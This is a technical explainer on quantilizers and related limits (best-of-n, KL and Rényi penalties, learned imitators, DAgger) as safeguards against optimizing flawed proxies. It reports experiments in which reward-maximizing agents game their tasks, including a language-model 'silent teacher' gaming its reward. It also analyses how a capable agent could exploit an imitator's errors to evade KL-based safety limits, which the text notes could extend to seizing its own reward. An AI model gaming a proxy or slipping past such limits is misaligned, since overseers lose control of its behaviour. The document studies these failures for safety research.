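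Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than output a, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F − G = p(a). All n draws score no higher than a with probability Fⁿ, and they all score lower with probability Gⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns a with probability

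Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹) ≤ n·p(a),

because the second bracket has n terms and none is greater than 1. The average hidden cost is at most nk. Best-of-100 thus has the same ceiling as a 0.01-quantilizer.

For the same ceiling, the quantilizer gets a better score than best-of-100. It always chooses from the top 1 per cent, whereas best-of-100 has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of drawing nothing from the top 1 per cent. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a single draw from the base distribution at most n/(n+1) of the time. For n = 100 this bound is 99.0 per cent, while the quantilizer beats a single draw about 99.5 per cent of the time.

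On the other hand, best-of-100 stays closer to the base distribution on average. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n has a KL divergence from the base distribution of at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, or about 5.2 bits for n = 100, compared with about 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer. This formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can't exceed one bit, however large n is. Because KL divergence is an average, it only weakly limits how much more likely a rare, harmful action can become, whereas the quantilizer's cap limits this directly for each action.

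A closer approximation to a 0.01-quantilizer is to draw 1,000 actions and choose at random among the best ten. On average, action a appears 1,000·p(a) times among the draws, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection. The probability of choosing a is therefore at most 100·p(a), the same cap as for an exact 0.01-quantilizer. Drawing 10,000 actions and choosing among the best hundred takes more computing power but locates the cut-off more accurately without changing the cap, whereas extra draws in best-of-n raise it.

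Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the effect of those extra draws, assuming a reward model whose squared error averages ε² over the base distribution. More draws make the sample more likely to contain a good response. But they also reach rarer responses, on which the reward model is more often wrong, and the resulting loss can grow in proportion to √n·ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1 for n = 10,000, ignoring a constant factor. The loss grows with the square root of n because a limit on average squared error rules out very large errors on all but the rarest responses. Taylor's bound assumes only a limit on average harm, so it grows in proportion to n.

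Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first as n increased, then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. Huang and colleagues propose setting the strength of optimization separately from the number of samples, as a quantilizer with a fixed q does. The guarantee for their method doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows.

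### What if unstated effects can be good?

Taylor's bound assumes that an action can be worse than its score but never better. Carey drops this assumption and writes true performance as U(a) + I(a), where U is the proxy utility and I is an implicit reward that may be positive or negative. The agent can rely only on the person's demonstrations being adequate, meaning that I averages at least −k over the person's actions.

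If the implicit reward can't exceed some limit c, quantilizing has the best guarantee. The quantilizer's average performance is at least its average proxy utility minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q. With c = 0, this is Taylor's bound. The last term can be much larger than k/q. If k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 0.01, then k/q is 0.1 and the last term is 0.99. This is because the person's low average harm might be the net result of small unstated benefits from 99 per cent of their actions and serious harm from the rest, and the quantilizer could drop all the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

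If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. In the ward example, suppose no plan can do more than 3 units of hidden harm, but some plans might do unlimited unstated good. The maximizer is guaranteed at least 10 − 3 = 7. A 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed only 8.1 − 3 = 5.1, because every plan it uses might do the full 3 units of harm, with unstated benefits from other plans making up the nurse's average. The imitator is guaranteed 4.62, as before. If the worst harm were 10 units, the imitator would have the best guarantee.

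If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some actions more often than the person does and others less often. Suppose the actions it takes more often are enormously harmful and the ones it takes less often are enormously beneficial. The harms and benefits can then offset each other enough to keep the person's average acceptable, while the strategy's average is arbitrarily bad.

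Carey's result for the unlimited case implies that real imitators have no guarantee, because they never match a person's probabilities exactly. Suppose a nurse chooses between two treatments half the time each, and her imitator chooses the first with probability 0.51. If the first has an implicit reward of −M and the second of +M, her average is 0 and the imitator's is −0.02M. With M equal to a million, the imitator loses 20,000. A more accurate imitator would lose less for the same M, but M has no limit, so the loss could still be arbitrarily large.

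The case for a learned imitator therefore also depends on a limit to what is at stake. If M is at most 10, the same imitator loses at most 0.2. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues also require a limit. A designer can set such a limit without knowing what people value, but still has to judge how much could depend on one decision.

Which of the three cases is realistic depends on the task. An AI that acts freely in the world can do enormous good or harm through distant consequences, so the unlimited case seems the right model. For a narrow task, it may be reasonable to assume that the people who set it have stated or demonstrated everything important, and that their actions don't have large benefits that nobody has noticed. People could also watch for lost benefits, switch the quantilizer off and correct its score. That would help only with benefits they know about, though losing unknown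 benefits may be easier to accept than causing new harm.

### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In each, the proxy utility differed from the measure of true performance, and people had supplied demonstrations.

- Mountain Car, with 901 demonstrated trajectories, which the experimenter produced by playing. A car between two hills should reach the finish as fast as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
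- Hopper, with 3,835 trajectories from Carey and a student volunteer. A simulated one-legged robot should stay up and travel far, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward.
- Video Pinball, with 380 trajectories from an existing collection of human play. The proxy is the game's score. True performance subtracts a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

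Carey ranked whole trajectories by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared these quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the trajectories and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers gamed all three tasks. In Mountain Car, the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, it leaned forward and fell over, and in Video Pinball, it trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in every task.

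The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but his detailed results fully support this only for the maximizer baselines.

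The theory does little to explain the pattern. Only Video Pinball meets the theory's condition, because the penalty there can never be positive, and in that game the quantilizers did worse than imitation. The bound only limits hidden cost, so it does not guarantee that a quantilizer will beat imitation. Carey also notes that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, and that the networks merely approximated what they were meant to imitate.

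Lack of data probably made this worse. The top 1 per cent is about 38 trajectories out of 3,835, but fewer than four out of 380. In Hopper, the trained agent used the average of its predicted movements instead of sampling from them, so Taylor's bound doesn't strictly apply. The experiments give good evidence that human demonstrations can prevent some kinds of gaming, but weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

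### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few choices?

One critic argued that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. That is 6.6 bits when q is 0.01, and 20 bits, about enough to choose four letters, when q is one in a million.

Both halves of the argument concern strategies drawn at random from all possible ones. In a long public list of random strategies, the first one in the top fraction q usually appears within a few multiples of 1/q entries. An optimizer needs only about log₂(1/q) bits to state that strategy's position, so it can do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, a strategy that takes n bits to specify makes up roughly one in 2ⁿ random strategies, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. The critic added that AI safety researchers had already found restricting an AI's output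 to be an unsatisfactory way to control it, and concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

The equivalence roughly measures how much choosing the AI does, but it leaves out what the AI chooses from. Suppose people operate a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts would nearly always make coffee. It uses two bits of choice, the same as someone who picks the best of four human attempts. If the base distribution consisted of random motor commands instead, almost every sample would just make the robot twitch. Getting coffee would take a q so small that k/q would no longer be a useful bound.

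The protection therefore comes from the base distribution. With q equal to one in a million, a quantilizer over human plans acts roughly like someone choosing from a million human plans. It is likely to cause a particular disaster only if a person would have caused it with probability around one in a million or more. A uniform distribution over outcomes isn't tied to how people behave in this way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution in its analysis of agents that tend to seek power.

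An older objection to agents that settle for good enough results is that they might build a maximizer to get those results. MIRI's answer relies on the base distribution. If a person would build a maximizer with probability one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with probability at most one in ten thousand, however well the idea scores. The same reasoning covers perverse plans, such as lowering cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. A human base distribution makes such plans rare but does not rule them out.

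### Is the proxy utility a pointer to values?

The proxy utility refers, at least roughly, to something people want. Someone has to choose what to score, such as complaints, profit or test results, and the AI has to predict it. But the score can consist entirely of observable quantities, and Taylor's bound holds whatever it measures, though a quantilizer needs a good proxy to be useful.

If a sign error makes the AI rank the nurse's plans from worst to best, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses from her worst 1 per cent. On average, it still does at most 100 times as much harm as she does, counting all harm and not only the hidden part. A maximizer with the same error would choose the worst plan it could find.

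A less extreme case comes from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A system produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward scores the worst output highest, though it looks informative because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. A maximizer always chooses the worst output, so its average acceptability is 0.4, compared with 0.743 for the system without optimization. A 0.5-quantilizer would choose the worst output only 4 per cent of the time and average 0.88. For q below about 0.06, quantilizing would be worse than not optimizing.

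Choosing at random among good-looking options also helps when an agent observes its reward incorrectly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that chooses at random among the states where it observes a reward of at least δ. If 100 states look that good and 10 of them are really worth nothing, the agent's long-run average reward is at least 0.9δ. A maximizer could spend all its time in one of those 10. The guarantee depends on how many of the good-looking states are really good, and it doesn't require a human base distribution.

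*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer causes catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical number of bits about what its designers want. If the designers limit the agent's optimization by keeping it close to a baseline, a modest number can be enough to improve on present performance. This fits the idea that the proxy is a crude pointer, useful as long as the agent doesn't rely on it too heavily.

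If only harmful actions score well on the proxy, then every small value of q selects harmful actions. Taylor's assumptions give no reason to discard the highest-scoring actions as well and sample from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile, since the hidden harm could just as well lie in that band. Discarding the top can make sense if the designer has grounds to think that the proxy's errors grow towards the extremes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a related assumption, subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that are unlike the system's typical ones.

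Choosing q also takes some knowledge of how bad the unlisted harm is. On the ward, the 0.2-quantilizer had the best guarantee of the four because heavy sedation did 10 units of harm. If it did 1 unit, k would be 0.01, and the 0.01-quantilizer would have the best guarantee, 10 − 1 = 9. Someone therefore has to estimate how much unlisted harm people do on average, in the same units as the proxy utility. This doesn't require listing the harms or finding them in the AI's model, but the estimate is still a judgement about what people care about.

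## When does the quantilizer guarantee fail?

On average, a q-quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much hidden harm as the person whose actions it samples. This bound gives little protection if the person already does a lot of hidden harm. If the nurse overlooks quiet patients in a tenth of her decisions and the proxy utility ignores this, a 0.1-quantilizer could overlook them every time. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that people may forget to include some possible failures in the proxy utility, but do not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves.

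The guarantee can fail even when the nurse is careful, because most useful agents make many decisions and sample from a learned model of people.

### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose that every hour for ten hours, the nurse decides whether to wake a patient for a check. She lets the patient sleep with probability 0.1, independently each hour. The proxy utility is the number of hours the patient sleeps through. Skipping one check does no harm, but after ten skipped in a row, an internal bleed may go unnoticed. The nurse skips all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

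A 0.1-quantilizer that decides hour by hour samples from the top tenth of her decisions. Each hour, every decision in that tenth is to let the patient sleep, so the quantilizer is certain to miss all ten checks. Each quantilized decision can multiply an action's probability by 1/q, so T decisions can multiply a sequence's probability by (1/q)ᵀ. With q = 0.1 and T = 10, the factor is ten billion.

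The worst case requires harm that builds up across decisions. If the harm from each decision didn't depend on the others, ten of the quantilizer's decisions would do at most 1/q times as much harm as ten of the nurse's. Taylor analysed this easier case, a series of independent decisions.

The agent could instead quantilize once over whole nights, ranking them by total score and sampling from the top tenth of the nurse's distribution. It would then miss all ten checks with probability at most one in a billion. It would also score lower than the hour-by-hour quantilizer, whose patients sleep through all 10 hours. Its patients would sleep through about 2.8 hours on average, compared with 1 hour for the nurse's. An hour-by-hour quantilizer could match the whole-night limit only by sampling from the top 79 per cent of decisions each hour, since 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1, and its patients would then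 sleep through only about 1.3 hours.

The same choice arises with language models. Best-of-n sampling over complete responses treats each response as one decision, so it raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most n. An agent that takes the best of ten options at each of twenty steps can raise the probability of a sequence by a factor of 10²⁰.

A real nurse's decision each hour would depend on her earlier ones. If she has missed three checks, she might skip a fourth with probability only 0.001, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then skip it with probability at most 0.01. Her caution slows the build-up of harm, provided the base distribution correctly describes what she would do at that point. But she rarely misses three checks in a row, so there may be no record of what she does next. Repeated quantilization tends to lead an agent into situations that people seldom reach, where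 a model of their behaviour is least reliable. An agent that quantilizes hard at every step might pursue its score through a series of actions that each look human.

### Quantilal control

Another approach is to limit how often the agent reaches each situation. Kosoy developed it for finite Markov decision processes, which have a finite number of states and actions, and in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Each state has a reward. Geometric discounting gives the reward after n steps a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Z_π(s) is the share of time, weighted in the same way, that policy π spends in state s.

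The cost assumption is that hidden harm has the same form as reward. Each state has an unknown penalty, which is never negative, and the person's average penalty is at most 1. A quantilal policy has the highest guaranteed value of the average reward minus η times the average penalty, where η sets how much the penalty matters. If an opponent could choose the penalties, the opponent would put them all on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the person. The policy therefore maximizes

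average reward − η · maxₛ Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where σ is the person's policy. Suppose one state is worth 10 points, all the others are worth nothing, and the person spends 1 per cent of the time in the valuable one. Doubling that time adds 0.1 to the average reward and η to the worst-case penalty, so it is worthwhile only if η is below 0.1.

A quantilal policy always exists. With geometric discounting, it needs to consider only the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that one can be computed exactly in polynomial time.

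The method is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It solves for φ(s,a), the share of time in which the process is in state s and the agent takes action a. The constraints make these shares add up to 1, agree with the transition probabilities, and stay at zero in states the person never visits. Each remaining state adds an inequality for the case where the opponent puts all the penalty on that state. The probability of taking action a in state s is φ(s,a) divided by the total share for s.

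In the ward example, the guarantee depends on what counts as a state. If the state records only whether the patient is asleep, the guarantee does not cover harm from ten missed checks, because that harm is not a penalty on any state. If the state also records the number of missed checks, the guarantee covers that harm. Designers therefore have to know enough about what people care about to include everything harm could depend on, though they don't have to say which states are harmful. Quantilizing a single decision does not require even that knowledge. Designers could use the whole history as the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, and the policy works only if the agent can see the current state.

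### Limiting the average instead of the ratio

Developers of language models usually limit KL divergence instead of the ratio of probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to maximize its score from a reward model minus β·KL(model‖base), where the base is the model before this training. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

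Suppose people cause some disaster with probability one in a billion, and an agent raises this to 1 per cent while keeping everything else in proportion. The divergence is

0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence stays small because the agent still rarely causes the disaster. A 0.01-quantilizer would cause it with probability at most 100 × 10⁻⁹, or one in ten million.

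The quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base distribution, so it would exceed a limit of 0.15 nats. We can compare the methods more fairly by allowing each one 4.6 nats. Both kinds of limit are bounds on Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL divergence, higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios, and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

| Measure with a limit of 4.6 nats | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
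|---|---|
| KL divergence | about 1 in 4 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Rényi divergence of order infinity (the quantilizer's cap) | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Whether an agent with a KL penalty would use this freedom depends on the reward. The agent would raise the disaster's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent only if the disaster's reward exceeded that of everything else by about 16β. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so ranking first by an enormous margin raises an action's probability no more than ranking first by a narrow one.

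A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is weaker than a limit on KL divergence. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that an agent with a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed reward, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could give a probability of nearly 1 per cent to something the base policy never does. Any finite limit on KL divergence would keep that probability at zero.

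### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The weakness of KL limits matters most when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The paper proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the errors cause the heavy tail, these policies may be no more useful than the base model.

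The proof uses a policy whose reward exceeds a high threshold t with probability c/t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more, while the divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as t grows. Suppose the base model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gets a reward above a million once in 100,000 responses has an average reward at least 10 higher, and its divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the base probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed 1/t³ case, a 0.01-quantilizer would produce such responses with probability at most 10⁻¹⁶, which is 100 times their probability under the base model.

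The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase reward and divergence together, which may also increase true utility. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because once the average reward is large, the agent may gain more by making rare errors more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

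If the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee this. Suppose true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the reward model scores responses exactly right when their utility is outside the range −1 to 1, but makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2 when it is inside. Then nearly all the responses with extremely high scores will be mediocre ones that the model overrates.

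The same paper considers an agent that picks at random among all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the fraction of responses above the threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, the agent's average true utility falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. For example, if half of all responses are worth 1 and half are worth −1, and one in a hundred of each kind gets 100 undeserved points of proxy reward, a 0.5-quantilizer averages 0.98 and a 0.1-quantilizer 0.9. A 0.01-quantilizer averages 0, because it chooses only from the responses with undeserved points. Making q too small here loses the benefit of quantilizing but does no worse than the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* likewise notes that a cap on the ratio still gives positive utility under heavy-tailed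 errors.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models give heavy-tailed scores, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for adversarial texts found one that scored about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary output. Using it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't explain why other researchers have seen true quality fall during training against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest the reason is that errors and utility are not independent.

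A designer can avoid infinite rewards by capping the score. But a cap would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to account for very large gains and losses, which matter to its owners.

### More cautious selection in language models

Later work has looked for limits that are stricter than KL divergence but looser than a strict cap. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, when training a model on human preferences. It treats the decline in quality as a statistical problem that arises when the data cover the possible responses poorly.

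Huang and colleagues use the same divergence to choose among sampled responses. A KL penalty makes a response's weight grow exponentially with its reward, while theirs makes it grow linearly above a cut-off, so very high scores have less influence. They also prove that no way of selecting responses can fully make up for errors in the reward model. If the best policy is concentrated on about 1 per cent of the base distribution and the reward model's typical error is 0.01, every method loses at least 0.025 in the worst case.

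Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) follow up the 2024 result in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward bounded, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The tail must fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to a change of scale. A tail of 1/t³ is too heavy for their theorem, but a ratio cap can still bound the average reward. If rewards are never negative, a 0.01-quantilizer's average reward is at most 100 times the base average. Both bounds limit how far the agent can inflate its average proxy reward, but they don't show that its responses are good.

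In their experiments, they trained a small language model with one reward model and checked it with a stronger one. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model rose at first, then collapsed as the language model moved away from its starting point. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two reward models' scores agreed more closely.

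Part of this advantage may come from stronger regularization, since the experiments used the same penalty weight throughout and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one. The heavy tails were also created artificially, by raising rewards to a power in a way that preserves their order, so a quantilizer would have chosen the same responses as before.

How cautious an agent should be may depend on the prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the reward distribution for each prompt, and select more cautiously when its tail is heavy than when it is light. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail here means many responses near the top score, not rare enormous errors. This method did better than fixed selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it uses only the scores to estimate how reliable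 the reward model is.

Designers can also make the score more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model needs no KL penalty. Training on the ordinary reward model without the penalty produced a policy that was far from the base model and performed badly. The penalty for unusual responses in *From Curiosity to Caution* has the same purpose, but it works only if harmful responses are unusual enough to trigger it.

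### A learned base distribution

Nobody knows the nurse's true probabilities, so in practice a quantilizer samples from a model trained on a record of her actions. Suppose she would never give ten times the normal dose, but the model gives that action a probability of one in 10,000. Taylor's bound still holds, but it limits harm relative to the model's average instead of the nurse's. A 0.01-quantilizer could give the overdose once in a hundred decisions.

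KL limits have the same weakness. Three divergences matter here:

- Training the imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small.
- The limit on the agent keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small.
- Safety requires KL(agent‖person) to be small.

Even if KL(human‖imitator) and KL(agent‖imitator) are small, KL(agent‖human) may not be. Suppose the human never gives an overdose, the imitator gives one with probability 0.01, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(human‖imitator) is about 0.01 nats and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

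The main theorem of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows how much freedom this gives a capable agent. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the actions and observations arise. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ. Trusted people choose the first k actions, then an agent with a utility function U that ranges from 0 to 1 takes over.

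Let E be an event that happens for the first time after the agent takes over, such as the ward's first power cut. Choose any target value v below the highest value that the agent could expect. Then some policy exceeds the target, and its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function, recognizes the event, or computes the number v·ξ, where ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy.

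To prove this, take any hypothesis about the nurse and add an instruction to do whatever scores best after a power cut. The instruction adds at most Δ bits, so the new hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until the power fails, so data from before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. When the power fails, hypotheses that predict score-maximizing behaviour hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. An agent that behaves this way therefore departs from the imitator by at most Δ bits, even if the nurse never would.

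The bound does not depend directly on k, the amount of human data. More data helps only because simple events are more likely to have happened already. The benefit grows extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The result is a serious objection to using an accurate predictor as a safety limit, but its assumptions are strong. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and real training may not favour simple programs as consistently as the ideal imitator does. The agent must also be able to find the high-scoring policy. The theorem is about high scores, and harm follows only if near-maximal scores require bad behaviour, for example because the agent can secure them only by taking control of its own reward. Δ might also be large, and an agent that handles one short conversation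 at a time could have a limit far below it.

### The silent teacher

The same paper tests part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The base model played a student in a conversation, and an agent played the teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent's policy could depart from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (small units of text).

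When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent with little further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

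A policy can stay within 10 nats of a model even if it always does something the model gives a probability of about one in 22,000. According to the paper, it is implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student. If that is right, the agent was much further from the people in the training data than from the model of them. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

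Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when total divergence was limited to 10 nats, and more frequent when the limit was 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore not much reassurance.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit the probability a predictor gives to simple behaviour, though the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. It does not test whether the best policies are generally simple, since silence was simple for other reasons.

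An agent that can predict rewards during a power cut can often predict normal behaviour during one too, but rewards can also apply where normal behaviour gives no guide. For example, we can recognize that a cure for malaria is good even if someone finds it by steps that no person would have taken. A designer could also compare summaries of whole conversations. A teacher who never speaks would look odd in such a summary, even if each new silence is predictable.

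### How far this applies to quantilizers

The theorem is about KL divergence, but the first part of its argument also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer can exploit actions that the imitator has failed to rule out, though it differs in how much it can raise their probability.

Suppose that after the power cut, the imitator gives harmful, high-scoring policies a total probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses one policy for the rest of its life follows a harmful one with probability at most one in 10,000. A KL limit equal to the quantilizer's own divergence, 6.6 bits, would allow a probability of 38 per cent. The ratio cap protects much better against a small error in the imitator. It gives no protection if q is below 2⁻²⁰, because the harmful policies could then fill the whole top fraction.

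Quantilizing step by step loses most of this advantage. With q = 0.01, each decision can make an action up to 100 times more likely, so three decisions can make a sequence a million times more likely, enough to make these policies almost certain. The imitator also updates on what the agent does, which is the same effect that benefited the silent teacher. After a few score-maximizing actions, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them, so it comes to predict more actions of the same kind.

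Choosing a whole policy at once avoids the build-up but gives up much of the score, as in the ward example. Another remedy is to use a base policy that asks a person for help when its hypotheses disagree. In theory, this prevents it from giving an action more probability than the person would.

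## How do imitation errors grow in new situations, and can asking for help contain them?

A copy of the nurse learns from situations she got into herself. Suppose it does something she would never do, such as entering one patient's dose in another patient's chart. It now has to work from a chart unlike any in the record, so it is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from anything she has dealt with. Researchers call this compounding error. The nurse can interrupt the process if the copy asks her for help at the right moments.

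### One mistake leads to another

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the copy makes T decisions in a row, each doing damage scored from 0 to 1. Let ε be its error rate in the situations the nurse gets into, which a designer can estimate from her records. The copy's total damage then exceeds hers by at most T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10.

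Some tasks reach this limit. Suppose the copy gets the first decision wrong in one run out of ten and makes no other errors on her charts. Its average error rate is then 0.1/100 = 0.001. But after a wrong first decision it never sees a familiar chart again, and all 100 decisions go as badly as possible. The average extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With the same average error rate, the extra cost would be about 4.9 if errors were equally likely at every step and the first one ruined the rest of the run, and 0.1 if each mistake did no further damage.

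*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The designer first trains a copy on the nurse's records. Then the copy acts, and the nurse writes down what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The designer adds her answers to the records, trains a new copy on all of them, and repeats the process. If an early copy misfiles a dose in training, later copies learn from the nurse's answer how to deal with it. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

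With this kind of correction, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total if the nurse takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always repair a mistake at a cost of 1, the limit for 100 decisions is 0.1 instead of 10. If a repair can cost up to 5, the limit is 0.5. If mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again.

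The two bounds also define ε differently. In the second, it is the error rate in situations the copy itself gets into, so reaching 0.001 may take more training. That training requires letting an unfinished copy make mistakes, which is harmless in a racing game but can harm patients on a hospital ward.

### When does the quadratic growth disappear?

Foster and colleagues show that learning from records alone is often not fundamentally harder than learning with correction, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but under the right conditions, learning from a given set of records can lead to a much smaller error than people had assumed.

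They analyze whole runs instead of single decisions. Until the copy first disagrees with the nurse, its run is identical to hers, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Call this chance p. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and R, the copy's extra cost is at most pR. A learner that maximizes the total log-probability of the recorded actions, the usual imitation objective, reduces p in proportion to 1/n as the number n of recorded runs grows, however long the runs are. A learner that only counts wrong decisions has this guarantee only for the average error per decision, ε. Since p can be as large as Tε, the bound on extra cost again includes a factor of T.

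With M candidate policies, the extra cost is at most 8R ln(2M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.014R. If all that matters is whether the patient recovers, R is 1 and the length of the stay doesn't affect the bound. If each of 100 decisions can add 1 to the cost, R is 100 and the bound is 1.4.

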